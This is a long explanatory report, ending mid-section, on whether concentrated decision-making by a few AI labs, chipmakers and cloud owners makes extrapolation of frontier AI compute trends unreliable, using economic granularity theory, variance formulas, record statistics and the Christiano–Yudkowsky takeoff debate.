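# Concentrated decision-making in frontier AI and the reliability of trend extrapolation

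## What trend extrapolation assumes and how concentration challenges it

Extrapolating a trend means forecasting a quantity by assuming that its past growth rate will continue. In AI the quantity is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2024 that training compute had been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and recommended that rate as the baseline expectation for future growth. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Growth by a factor of 4 a year for five years gives a factor of 1,024, so the forecast is little more than the past growth rate applied over five years.

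Forecasts of this kind usually concern frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Very few organisations can build one. A few labs train the models, a few companies design and make the chips, a few more own the data centres, and some governments can block any of them. In this report, a decider is any such organisation that can visibly move a data series with a single choice. It is disputed whether a trend produced by so few deciders deserves the trust that forecasters give to trends in general.

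### What a straight line assumes

Epoch AI says it measures how a quantity has grown, looks into the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. The obstacles it considers most credible are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how AI research works, such as its automation.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gave the assumption an exact form. They took the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, wrote it as *y*, and supposed that

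*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*).

Here *μ* is the drift, the average growth rate of the series (negative for a falling cost), and *n* is the noise, the shock that moves each year's growth away from that rate. The series therefore equals its starting value, plus *μ* times the number of years, plus the sum of all the shocks, so each shock changes the level permanently. Forecasters had more commonly fitted a fixed line through the data, and under that model a shock in one year does not affect the next. If an AI lab cancels a giant training run, a fixed line implies that the series will soon be back where it would have been, while Farmer and Lafond's equation implies that growth resumes from the lower point. A one-time shift like this is a level shock. A slope shock is worse for the forecaster because it changes *μ* from then on.

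If the shocks of different years are independent, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of years, while the typical accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. A strong enough drift therefore eventually outweighs the noise, even in a series that a single company controls, provided that the drift stays constant.

Farmer and Lafond tested how reliably trends continue by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at past dates, then comparing the forecasts with what followed. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, even though the method used no information about why any particular cost had moved. Expert judgement does not always do as well. Forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The 53-technology test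 is good evidence for straight-line extrapolation, with the reservation that it covers only unit costs, while training compute is a quantity that somebody decides to buy.

Joel Becker, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who writes as joelbkr, thinks hardly anyone in AI reasons their way into trusting straight-line extrapolation. In his view, set out in *Straight lines on graphs*, people guess how AI will go and later notice that the line did better than their guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would bend, including United Nations demographers who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off and energy analysts who kept expecting solar installation to do so. For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted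 already. Applied to seven years of AI scaling, the rule gives a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance that the trend ends within two more years.

Lindy's law is meant for cases where we know little about what drives a trend, though, and people do know something about how frontier AI works. Such specific knowledge can make forecasts more accurate than extrapolation alone. When CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared a crowd of human forecasters with projections from historical data, the crowd did better on 50 percent of the metrics and worse on 19 percent, with the rest tied.

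A forecasting question is trend-like if past growth predicts the answer well, and event-like if the answer depends on one or a few particular events. "How much computing power will chipmakers sell in 2028?" looks trend-like. "Will a certain lab release its next model before June?" is event-like, because there is no past growth rate to extend and the forecaster has to guess what the lab will decide and when. The same distinction appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk. The supplement grants that a line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two, but it declines to predict when somebody will put 10^27 FLOP into a training run, which it describes as a hard call.

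### The argument from concentration

The case against extending lines in frontier AI has four steps.

1. Growth curves are smooth because many independent contributions average out.
2. A few deciders set the main series of frontier AI.
3. A few decisions do not average out.
4. So these series can behave like particular events: one choice may bend or break them, and past growth is then a poor guide.

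The argument applies an idea from macroeconomics to AI forecasting. It has no single canonical text, and its parts come from people who were mostly arguing about something else.

Premise 1 rests on the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent quantities varies less as their number grows. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about innovation on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2018. He disputed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that AI progress comes in large lumps, citing research that finds most of the value of innovation in many small improvements. But ideas may well arrive steadily while the size of the largest training run depends on one company's budget, so someone can agree with Hanson about research and still doubt extrapolations of the compute trend.

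The main support for premise 2 is the rising cost of training. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Much of the hardware belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud and data-centre capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and often Oracle. Chip manufacture is even more concentrated. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay first posted in 2012, Gwern cited an industry count of twenty manufacturers for an old generation of chips and five for the newest one of the time. Gwern concluded that a government could steer Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors per chip, by acting on a few factories. Gwern argued that the law's reliability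 over about sixty years could not show what would happen if somebody tried to slow it, because nobody had seriously tried in that time.

Premise 3 comes from macroeconomics. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that the fortunes of individual firms do not cancel out when a few firms are very large, although economists had long assumed that they would in an economy with millions of firms. Economists call this condition granularity. Gabaix estimated that firm-specific fluctuations at the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. One of his examples is a single decision by Microsoft, which paid its shareholders a one-time dividend of $24 billion in December 2004, and growth in total US personal income rose from 0.6 to 3.7 percent.

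The word "can" in step 4 matters because a series may hold steady even when someone has the power to move it. The forecasting lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* suggest asking two questions about any government statistic before extending it: how much direct power the executive has over it, and how much it has fluctuated in the past. In the notes' two examples, apprehensions at the border have changed fast more than once, but deportations from the United States barely changed under a new president with a very different immigration policy: they numbered 332,227 in 2016, under President Obama, and 337,287 in 2018, under President Trump.

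People who accept all four steps conclude that forecasters should put much wider error bars on frontier AI curves or stop treating the data as a trend.

Others reject premise 1, arguing that pressure makes curves smooth and the number of contributors matters little. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* presents Moore's law as something close to legislation. The semiconductor industry wrote the expected pace into a shared roadmap, every firm worked towards the same targets, and even the chief executives of chip companies were largely locked in. This would add the pull towards the line that the equation above lacks, because a firm that falls behind either speeds up or loses its place to a rival. If so, five decision-makers could produce as straight a line as five thousand. This view can be tested, because it implies that level shocks should fade within a few years.

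A third group can accept every step of the argument and still resist its pessimistic conclusion. They dispute what follows from step 4, since a series that is unreliable as a trend may still be predictable from plans. If a handful of organisations determine the series, a forecaster can study their budgets, orders and building sites instead of the curve, and may learn more that way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes this approach. It forecasts the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Instead of extending the past growth of compute, it uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach one-month tasks at 50 percent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old compute trend is extended.

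### Sums, records and dated acts

The argument does not bear equally on everything that forecasters plot, because the series differ in how much one decider can do to them.

Some series are sums, and one contributor to a sum can change sharply while the total changes much less. One such total is the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which analysts count in H100-equivalents (units of the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, this total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 26 percent in an average quarter. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

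How much one decision-maker can change a total depends on its share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had switched off half its capacity and nobody else had taken it over, the world total would have dropped by at most 7.5 percent. That is less than a month's growth at the pace of 2025, when the stock of AI compute tripled. Premise 2 is therefore weaker here than talk of "a few labs" suggests, although the hyperscalers and chipmakers have larger shares than any lab.

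Other series are records, such as the largest training run or the largest data centre. One organisation can raise a record alone, and spending by the others doesn't affect it. A record stays the same until somebody beats it, so the growth rate a forecaster estimates depends heavily on the latest increase. The lecture notes include an example from between one year's course and the next. Google's PaLM had taken the record from Megatron-Turing NLG with less than twice the compute, and that one model lowered the apparent recent growth rate from 10 times a year to 2. Epoch AI partly remedies this by using the ten largest models, so that a single outlier counts for less.

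Analysts also can't plot a record until it becomes public. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold each year, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may not have trained anything that large, or one may have done so without outsiders being able to tell, because estimates for closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

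The rest are individual events, such as a model release, a cancelled order, or a new export rule. They have no growth rate. A forecaster can get a smoother quantity by counting them, for instance the number of frontier models that all developers release in a year, but cannot use that count to predict when a particular lab will act.

The 1,000-fold forecast for 2030 concerns the largest models, so it is a forecast of the record or something close to it. Total chip sales are a weaker guide to that record than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. Because that share is so small, one developer could push the record far above the trend, or all developers could leave it unbroken for years, with little change in total chip sales.

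## The case that concentration makes AI trends unreliable

A total with a few large parts varies more from year to year than one with many small parts. How much more depends on how unequal the parts are and how closely they move together, and a short formula accounts for both.

### The variance of a total

Suppose forecasters expect lab *i* to have a share *wᵢ* of several labs' total compute at the end of the year. If each lab ends up with *eᵢ* percent more compute than expected, the total is off by *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … percent. The simplest assumption is that these misses have the same standard deviation *s* (their typical size) at every lab, and the same correlation *r* between any two labs. If *r* is 0, knowing one lab's miss doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, all labs miss by the same percentage in the same direction.

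The variance of the total's miss, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts. Each lab contributes *wᵢ*²*s*² on its own account, and these contributions add up to *s*²*H*, where *H* is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Each pair of labs *i* and *j* also contributes 2*wᵢwⱼrs*². Since the shares sum to 1, the square of their sum is 1 too, and subtracting the squared shares leaves 1 − *H* for the products of different labs' shares. The pairs therefore contribute *s*²*r*(1 − *H*) altogether, and

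variance of the total's miss = *s*²[*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)].

For *N* equal and independent labs, *r* is 0 and *H* is *N* × (1/*N*)², or 1/*N*. The standard deviation of the total is then *s*/√*N*. This 1/√*N* rule quantifies the law of large numbers. A hundred such labs have a tenth of the noise of one, and halving the noise takes four times as many labs. When the labs are unequal, 1/*H* replaces *N*, so economists call 1/*H* the effective number of units.

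Correlation limits how much averaging across labs can reduce the noise. If *r* is above zero, the noise never falls below *s*√*r*, however many small labs there are, because a shock that hits every lab doesn't average out.

### Five labs as an example

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models.

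| Lab | Compute, thousand H100-equivalents | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 0.222 |

*H* is about 0.22, so the effective number of labs is about 4.5. Five equal labs would have an effective number of 5, so almost all of the concentration comes from there being only five labs rather than from inequality between them. Errors in the estimates don't change *H* much. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and using either end keeps *H* between 0.22 and 0.24.

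If each lab's compute typically misses its forecast by 30 percent in a year, the formula gives the following noise for the total.

| Correlation between labs | Five labs | 100 equal labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 21% |

Concentration makes the total almost five times as noisy if the labs are independent, but only about a tenth noisier if their correlation is 0.5. The small number of labs is therefore a good reason to distrust the compute trend only if most surprises are specific to individual labs. If the main danger is that investors lose interest in AI, or that chips run short everywhere, the trend would be nearly as fragile with a hundred labs.

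The 30 percent is an assumption, but growth in 2025 provides a rough check. Based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), growth that year ranged from a factor of 3.0 at SpaceXAI to 5.7 at Anthropic. The standard deviation of the five labs' logarithmic growth rates is 0.23. This is only one year of data on five labs, and some of the spread must be estimation error, since the interval for Google DeepMind's compute in 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. But the spread between labs doesn't include any shock that affected all of them equally. If the correlation between labs is 0.5, a spread of 0.23 implies noise of about 0.33 at each, so 30 percent is at least the right order of magnitude.

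The correlation could also be negative, because labs compete for the same chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved compute equal to nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 from one lab to another, without changing the total. At a correlation of −0.2, the noise in the five-lab total falls from 14 to 8 percent.

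The total in this example covers only the five labs. Epoch AI uses 16 million H100-equivalents as its reference figure for all working AI compute worldwide at the end of 2025. Independent noise of 30 percent at each of the five labs would change that larger total by only about 5 percent.

A 14 percent shock is small compared with the trend growth. By Epoch AI's medians, the five labs' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, and at that pace it grows 14 percent in about five weeks. If every year brought an independent shock of this size, the typical error after five years would be around a third, which is small compared with a forecast of 1,000-fold growth. So independent yearly shocks aren't enough to make the trend unreliable, however few labs there are.

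Slope shocks, which change a lab's growth rate, cause larger forecast errors. Suppose that each lab's growth rate shifts once, by a typical 30 percent a year, and stays shifted. If the labs' shares stay roughly the same, the growth rate of the total shifts by 14 percent a year, and after five years the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If the labs' shifts have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is nearly 3. The argument from concentration is therefore most serious for decisions that change a growth rate for years, such as a lab giving up on larger models, and much less serious for a delayed data centre.

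### Why the largest firms do not cancel out

The evidence that firms' own shocks can move a total in practice comes from national economies. Gabaix began with the same formula, setting *r* to 0. He put the noise in a large American firm's yearly productivity growth at 12 percent. In an economy of a million equal firms, total output would then vary by 12 percent divided by 1,000, or 0.012 percent a year. Actual fluctuations are around 1 percent, which is why economists had usually looked for shocks that affect every firm, such as changes in interest rates.

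But firm sizes are far from equal. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size halves when that size doubles. Among *N* such firms, the largest is typically about *N* times as big as the smallest. The average firm is about ln *N* times as big as the smallest, because the largest firms get bigger as *N* grows and pull the average up. All *N* firms together are therefore about *N* ln *N* times as big as the smallest, which makes the largest firm's share of the total about 1/ln *N*. The noise in the total shrinks only as fast as this share does.

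For a million firms, √*N* is 1,000 but ln *N* is about 14. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms that follow Zipf's law, output typically varied by 1.4 percent a year, more than a hundred times as much as with firms of equal size. The result doesn't depend on Zipf's law holding exactly. Averaging works better when very large firms are somewhat rarer, but it reaches the 1/√*N* rate only when they are so rare that the variance of firm sizes is finite.

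Gabaix also needed to assume that a firm doesn't become much steadier as it grows. He argued that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new shops are exposed to the same shocks as the old ones. The data mostly support this. At most, a firm's volatility falls with the sixth root of its size, so a firm 64 times as large is still at least half as volatile. If large firms were collections of independent small ones, it would be an eighth as volatile. The same reasoning applies to a lab with ten data centres, because a single decision-maker controls them all.

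His estimate that the 100 largest firms explain about a third of the variation in American output growth uses data from 1951 to 2008. For each year, he took the growth in each firm's sales per worker, subtracted the average for the group (or, in another version, for the firm's industry), weighted the result by the firm's sales relative to GDP, and added up the weighted figures. After a correction for the number of variables, this sum explained between 24 and 48 percent of the variation in GDP growth, depending on the version.

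One such shock was the ten-week strike in 1970 at General Motors, whose sales the year before had equalled 2.47 percent of GDP. The company's productivity fell by about 20 percent relative to its industry, which by itself took about half a percentage point off GDP growth. If the knock-on effects were as large as Gabaix estimated for the economy in general, the strike would account for roughly half of that year's shortfall in growth. But General Motors' sales fell by 31 percent in 1970 and rose by 36 percent in 1971 (both in logarithmic terms), so a forecaster who had ignored the strike and kept extending the earlier trend would soon have been about right again.

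Gabaix called his results provisional. A large firm may do badly because the economy does. Subtracting the average of other firms removes such common influences only if they affect large and small firms in similar or predictable ways. He did find that the growth rates of the top 100 firms were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.07. Assuming the same of AI labs would be rash, because they sell similar products and compete for similar chips.

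Comparing countries provides another test. If concentration matters, small economies should be more volatile, because they have fewer firms and their largest firms weigh more. In New Zealand, for example, a single dairy company, Fonterra, accounts for a fifth of all exports, and the next-largest dairy producer is about 1 percent of its size. In *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies*, di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that small economies are more volatile. In their data on 143 countries, an economy ten times as large is about 28 percent less volatile, after adjusting for income. If large countries just had more firms of the same sizes, the 1/√*N* rule would make it 68 percent less volatile.

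Small countries differ from large ones in other ways too, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. But di Giovanni and Levchenko also built a model in which all shocks start at individual firms, and in it volatility fell with country size at about the same rate as in the data. Small countries were also more volatile in a standard model of international business cycles, but the effect was about a hundredth as large.

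This is convincing evidence that a few large units can make a total noisy, but it applies less well to AI compute. American output per head grows by about 2 percent a year and fluctuates by nearly as much, so a shock from one firm can cancel much of a year's growth. In the five-lab example, the noise is only about a tenth of the drift.

### Suppliers that everyone shares

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows how supply links can make firms' output rise and fall together, even when each shock starts in a single firm or sector.

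In their model, every industry makes its product from labour and other industries' products. An industry's influence measures how strongly a shock there moves total output, and the influences sum to 1. In the extreme case, one industry, the hub, supplies all the others. If labour has a weight of *α* in production and there are *n* industries, the hub's influence is (1 − *α*) + *α*/*n*, and every other industry's is *α*/*n*. As *n* grows, the influence of each of the other industries shrinks towards zero, but the hub's never falls below 1 − *α*.

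Influences can replace shares in the variance formula. When *α* is one half and *n* is large, the squared influences sum to about 0.25, so an economy with thousands of equal customers has an effective number of only four.

A hub may have few direct customers, which makes it hard to spot. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that two economies can match in how much each industry sells directly to others and still differ greatly in volatility, if the big suppliers in only one of them all rely on the same source. The American car industry had such links in 2008. Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's rivals, because the three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival could have disrupted Ford's production within days.

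Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that dividing the US economy into twice as many industries removes at most about 10 percent of the noise, compared with 29 percent under the 1/√*N* rule. The estimate assumes that the pattern they measured among several hundred industries holds when industries are divided more finely.

In early 2025, a fault in one company's product held up several buyers of AI chips at once, though no lab had changed its plans. According to Epoch AI, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers.

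Shared suppliers raise the correlation between labs. When that correlation is high, the reliability of a trend depends heavily on the number of suppliers and hardly at all on the number of labs. This strengthens the argument from concentration, but it also means that the most important decision-makers may be chipmakers and the cloud owners who provide much of the labs' compute.

### Cost curves average over components

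Many of the curves that forecasters extend track costs, which are not sums over firms. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model to explain why a technology's cost often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles.

In the model a technology has *n* components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. A change to one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. In the basic version each component affects *d* components, counting itself, and progress consists of repeating one kind of attempt:

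1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

In a model with a single component, each attempt produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, an attempt beats it with probability *c*, and a success halves the cost on average. Improvements therefore get rarer as the cost falls. The next one takes about ten attempts at a cost of 1/10 and about a thousand at 1/1,000. The average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*).

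Dependence between components slows this down. An attempt that redraws *d* costs at once succeeds only if their new sum is lower than the old one. As costs fall, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to the *d*th power of the current cost. In the long run, the technology's total cost is proportional to *t* raised to the power −1/(*γd*\*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component (it equals 1 in the example above) and *d*\* is the complexity of the design. If *γd*\* is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost to about 80 percent of its previous level, a common figure for real technologies.

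When every component affects the same number of others, *d*\* equals *d*. When that number varies, a component can improve through an attempt on itself or on any component that affects it, and its fastest route is the attempt that redraws the fewest costs. The bottleneck is the component whose fastest route redraws the most costs, and *d*\* is the number of costs that route redraws.

The number of components doesn't appear in the exponent, so it doesn't affect the long-run rate of progress, but it can affect how smooth that progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components, four of which were equally slow to improve. Its cost fell steadily because the four averaged out. In another design, one component was much slower to improve than the rest and came to dominate the cost, which stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve that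 component succeeded.

McNerney and colleagues suggested ways to test the model on the designs of real technologies but left the tests for later. The attempts in the model are also random, whereas engineers learn from what they have tried before.

The model supports the premise that smooth curves come from averaging, but not the inference that having few decision-makers makes them rough. It averages over a product's components and doesn't include firms. A single company could produce a steady cost curve if its product had hundreds of equally important components, and a thousand competing companies could produce a stepped one if they were all stuck on the same component. So we can't infer from a smooth cost curve that many firms were behind it.

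Firms also matter because they affect the number of attempts. A company that closes a research programme stops work on every component at once. The curve of cost against attempts would not change, but forecasters often plot cost against time, and that curve would flatten.

In AI, the important components may be few. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with a version that lacked the improvements made since 2017. At small scale, a handful of changes accounted for most of the gain in efficiency, and many contributed little. This fits poorly with Hanson's picture of innovation as many small improvements. It suggests that algorithms could advance in jumps even with a hundred labs working on them. However, different changes may matter most in large models.

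### Records do not average out

The variance formula for a total doesn't apply to the largest training run, because the largest run is a maximum and smaller runs don't offset an outlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs, for example, were far above the trend at the time.

*Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) reviews the statistics of maxima, which differ from those of averages. If *N* independent quantities each have bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of size 1, their average has noise of 1/√*N*. The largest of them typically lies about √(2 ln *N*) above the mean, and its noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(2 ln *N*). Going from 100 labs to 10,000 would cut the noise in the average by 90 percent but the noise in the maximum by only about 30 percent.

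Even with only a few labs, the size of the largest training run varies considerably more than the average. Suppose that each lab's biggest run has the same expected size, with independent Gaussian noise of 30 percent on a logarithmic scale. With five labs, the average varies by about 13 percent and the largest run by about 20 percent. With 100 labs, the average varies by 3 percent, but the largest run still varies by about 13 percent.

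With Gaussian noise, the noise in the record shrinks as *N* grows. If very large values are more common, so that their frequency falls off only exponentially, the noise in the record doesn't shrink. If their frequency falls off as a power law, as it does for firm sizes, the noise increases. Forecasters plot compute on a logarithmic scale, which turns a power law into an exponential tail. If the sizes of training runs follow a power law, then adding independent labs would not make the record look steadier on the chart.

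Records would therefore be erratic in a crowded industry too, and concentration is not the main reason they are erratic. Having few labs even helps forecasters in one way, because they can list the companies able to set the next record and look at what each is building.

Totals and records differ less when a few members are enormous. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that the sum of many quantities is normally much larger than the largest of them, but if the tail is heavy enough, one member can be about as large as all the others combined. Such a total behaves much like a record. The five labs are well short of this, since OpenAI, the largest, has 28 percent of their combined compute.

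Forecasters can get a steadier series by tracking runs ranked below the largest. For a large number of independent runs with Gaussian or exponential tails, formulas from Majumdar and colleagues imply that the tenth-largest run varies only about a quarter as much as the largest. This is a good reason for Epoch AI to base its trend on the top ten models. But a government that wants to know when somebody will first train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP needs a forecast of the largest run, because the tenth-largest may not pass that mark until much later.

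## The case that trends hold even when few firms decide

AI trends could hold even if a few firms decide them, for any of four reasons. Growth may be so fast that single decisions hardly matter. Rivals may take over whatever one firm gives up. The whole industry may plan around the same trend. Or each firm may improve its products in so many small steps that its own progress is smooth. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

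### Fast growth hides most shocks

Growth by a factor of 4 a year adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the logarithm of a series each year, and 5.5 over four years. If the series also has independent shocks of 14 percent every year, as in the five-lab example, they typically add up to 0.14 × √4, or 0.28, over the four years, which is a twentieth of the trend growth. A forecaster who expects the series to grow 256-fold in four years will usually get the date wrong by only about ten weeks.

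A single decision converts into a delay in the same way. If a series grows by a factor of *g* a year and a decision divides it once by *k*, the series reaches every later level ln *k* / ln *g* years late. When growth is 4 times a year, a halving delays the series by six months and a 90 percent cut delays it by 20 months. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, a halving would cause a delay of 35 years. If OpenAI's share of the five-lab total disappeared and nobody replaced it, the total would run about three months behind schedule.

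Those are level shocks. A slope shock looks the same at first but then keeps getting worse, as the table shows for a series that starts at 1.

| Years | Growth stays at 4× a year | One halving in year 1, then 4× | Growth falls to 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 32 |

After three years at the slower rate, the series is at an eighth of the forecast level, and it needs another three years to reach the level forecast for that date. Smaller changes of slope are harder to notice. If growth falls from 4 to 3 times a year, the first year's figure is only two standard deviations below the forecast (with noise of 14 percent), which could be chance. But after five years the series is at a quarter of the forecast level.

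So fast growth protects a forecast from everything except a change in the growth rate. But that rate is largely the result of what a few companies chose to spend, and they don't have to keep increasing their spending at the same pace. The cost of the largest training runs has been growing 2.4-fold a year, or 80-fold in five years. Continuing the trend therefore takes a much larger financial commitment each year.

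A slope shock must also come early enough to affect the milestone. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast, a slowdown in compute from about 2028 delays AI's ability to do one-month tasks by four years. Becker, writing as joelbkr, has since said he is inclined to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones before any such slowdown takes effect. He adds that the forecast may underestimate progress, because it treats all algorithmic progress as limited by compute and leaves out research AI systems might do themselves.

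### Rivals fill the gaps

A lab that holds back can expect to lose customers and staff to its competitors. If chips are scarce, competitors will buy the ones it no longer wants, and total compute will depend on how many chips the factories can make. Competition would then cancel out the effect of one lab cutting back, which is the kind of shock that most worries people about having so few labs.

If the lab with the largest training run stops scaling up, the effect on the record for training run size depends on how far behind the runner-up is. Suppose the runner-up's largest run is half the size of the record and quadruples each year. The record stands still for six months and then rises again. If the runner-up's largest run is a tenth the size, the pause lasts 20 months.

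Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known argument that competition makes technological progress gradual. He defended it against Yudkowsky in a long online conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), about whether AI would become powerful suddenly. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone can build a very valuable system, somebody can build a slightly worse one, which is also valuable.
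2. When a lot of money is at stake, many people try, and they soon use up the easy improvements.
3. The leading project then has to advance in small steps, and large jumps happen mostly in areas that few people had bothered with.

Much of the conversation was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Go far better than its predecessors. Christiano thought the jump was worth a few years of ordinary progress and attributed it to the change from programs written by individuals to a project at a large lab. Yudkowsky took the argument to be that such a jump couldn't happen with more advanced AI, because by then everybody would already be spending what they could afford, as in a highly competitive manufacturing industry. Christiano agreed that neglected things are easier to improve. He also predicted, as a separate claim, that people would spend heavily on all the relevant technologies, eventually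 trillions of dollars.

Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument assumes steady spending and concludes that capabilities will improve steadily, so it can't be used in compute forecasts to show that spending itself will be steady.

Yudkowsky granted part of the case. He agreed that with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in chip factories, it is hard to get a chip with transistors 50 percent better than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. His main objection was that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows if it causes 1.001. He also pointed to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and surprised specialists even though they had seen its predecessor.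 He thought one could probably find precedents for its parts scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put them all together. If he is right about that, no rival was ready to build such a system had DeepMind not done so.

The reactor example is about what AI can do and has little bearing on how many chips companies buy. Yudkowsky said that some processes stay on course despite sudden events, and he expected world economic output to do so until AI abruptly ended the world. Someone who forecasts only compute could agree with both men.

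The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a reply from Gwern that applies to trends of every kind. Gwern describes progress as a stack of sigmoids, S-shaped curves in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off, so a trend continues only if the next technology arrives in time. Go programs based on the older search methods had stagnated before AlphaGo. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h and has stayed there because nobody had enough economic reason to develop something better.

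Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract more people than fields that depend on a few hard breakthroughs. Crowded fields may therefore progress smoothly because of the kind of work they involve rather than the number of people in them, and adding competitors to another kind of field might not make its progress smoother. It's also unclear where a field ends. Few people were building powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if we count balloons and airships.

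Competition can also take much longer than expected to lower prices. Christiano predicted that rivals would reduce the price premium on Nvidia's chips, which he estimated at a factor of ten. He admitted that he had already lost one version of this bet by moving most of his Nvidia investment into other chip companies, whose shares had risen 50 percent over the previous year while Nvidia's rose 70 percent. In the AI boom that followed, Nvidia's profit margins grew. On the larger question, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff of AI a probability of about one third.

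Competition is a good reason to expect the compute trend to continue if one lab drops out. But it doesn't protect the trend from a shock that hits all the labs, and it might make such a shock worse. If each lab is scaling up mainly because the others are, a slowdown by two or three gives the rest a reason to spend less.

### An industry that plans around the curve

Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that held because people worked to maintain it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, extrapolated from five data points to predict that the most economical number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was about right, and in 1975, by then at Intel, he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by 1980.

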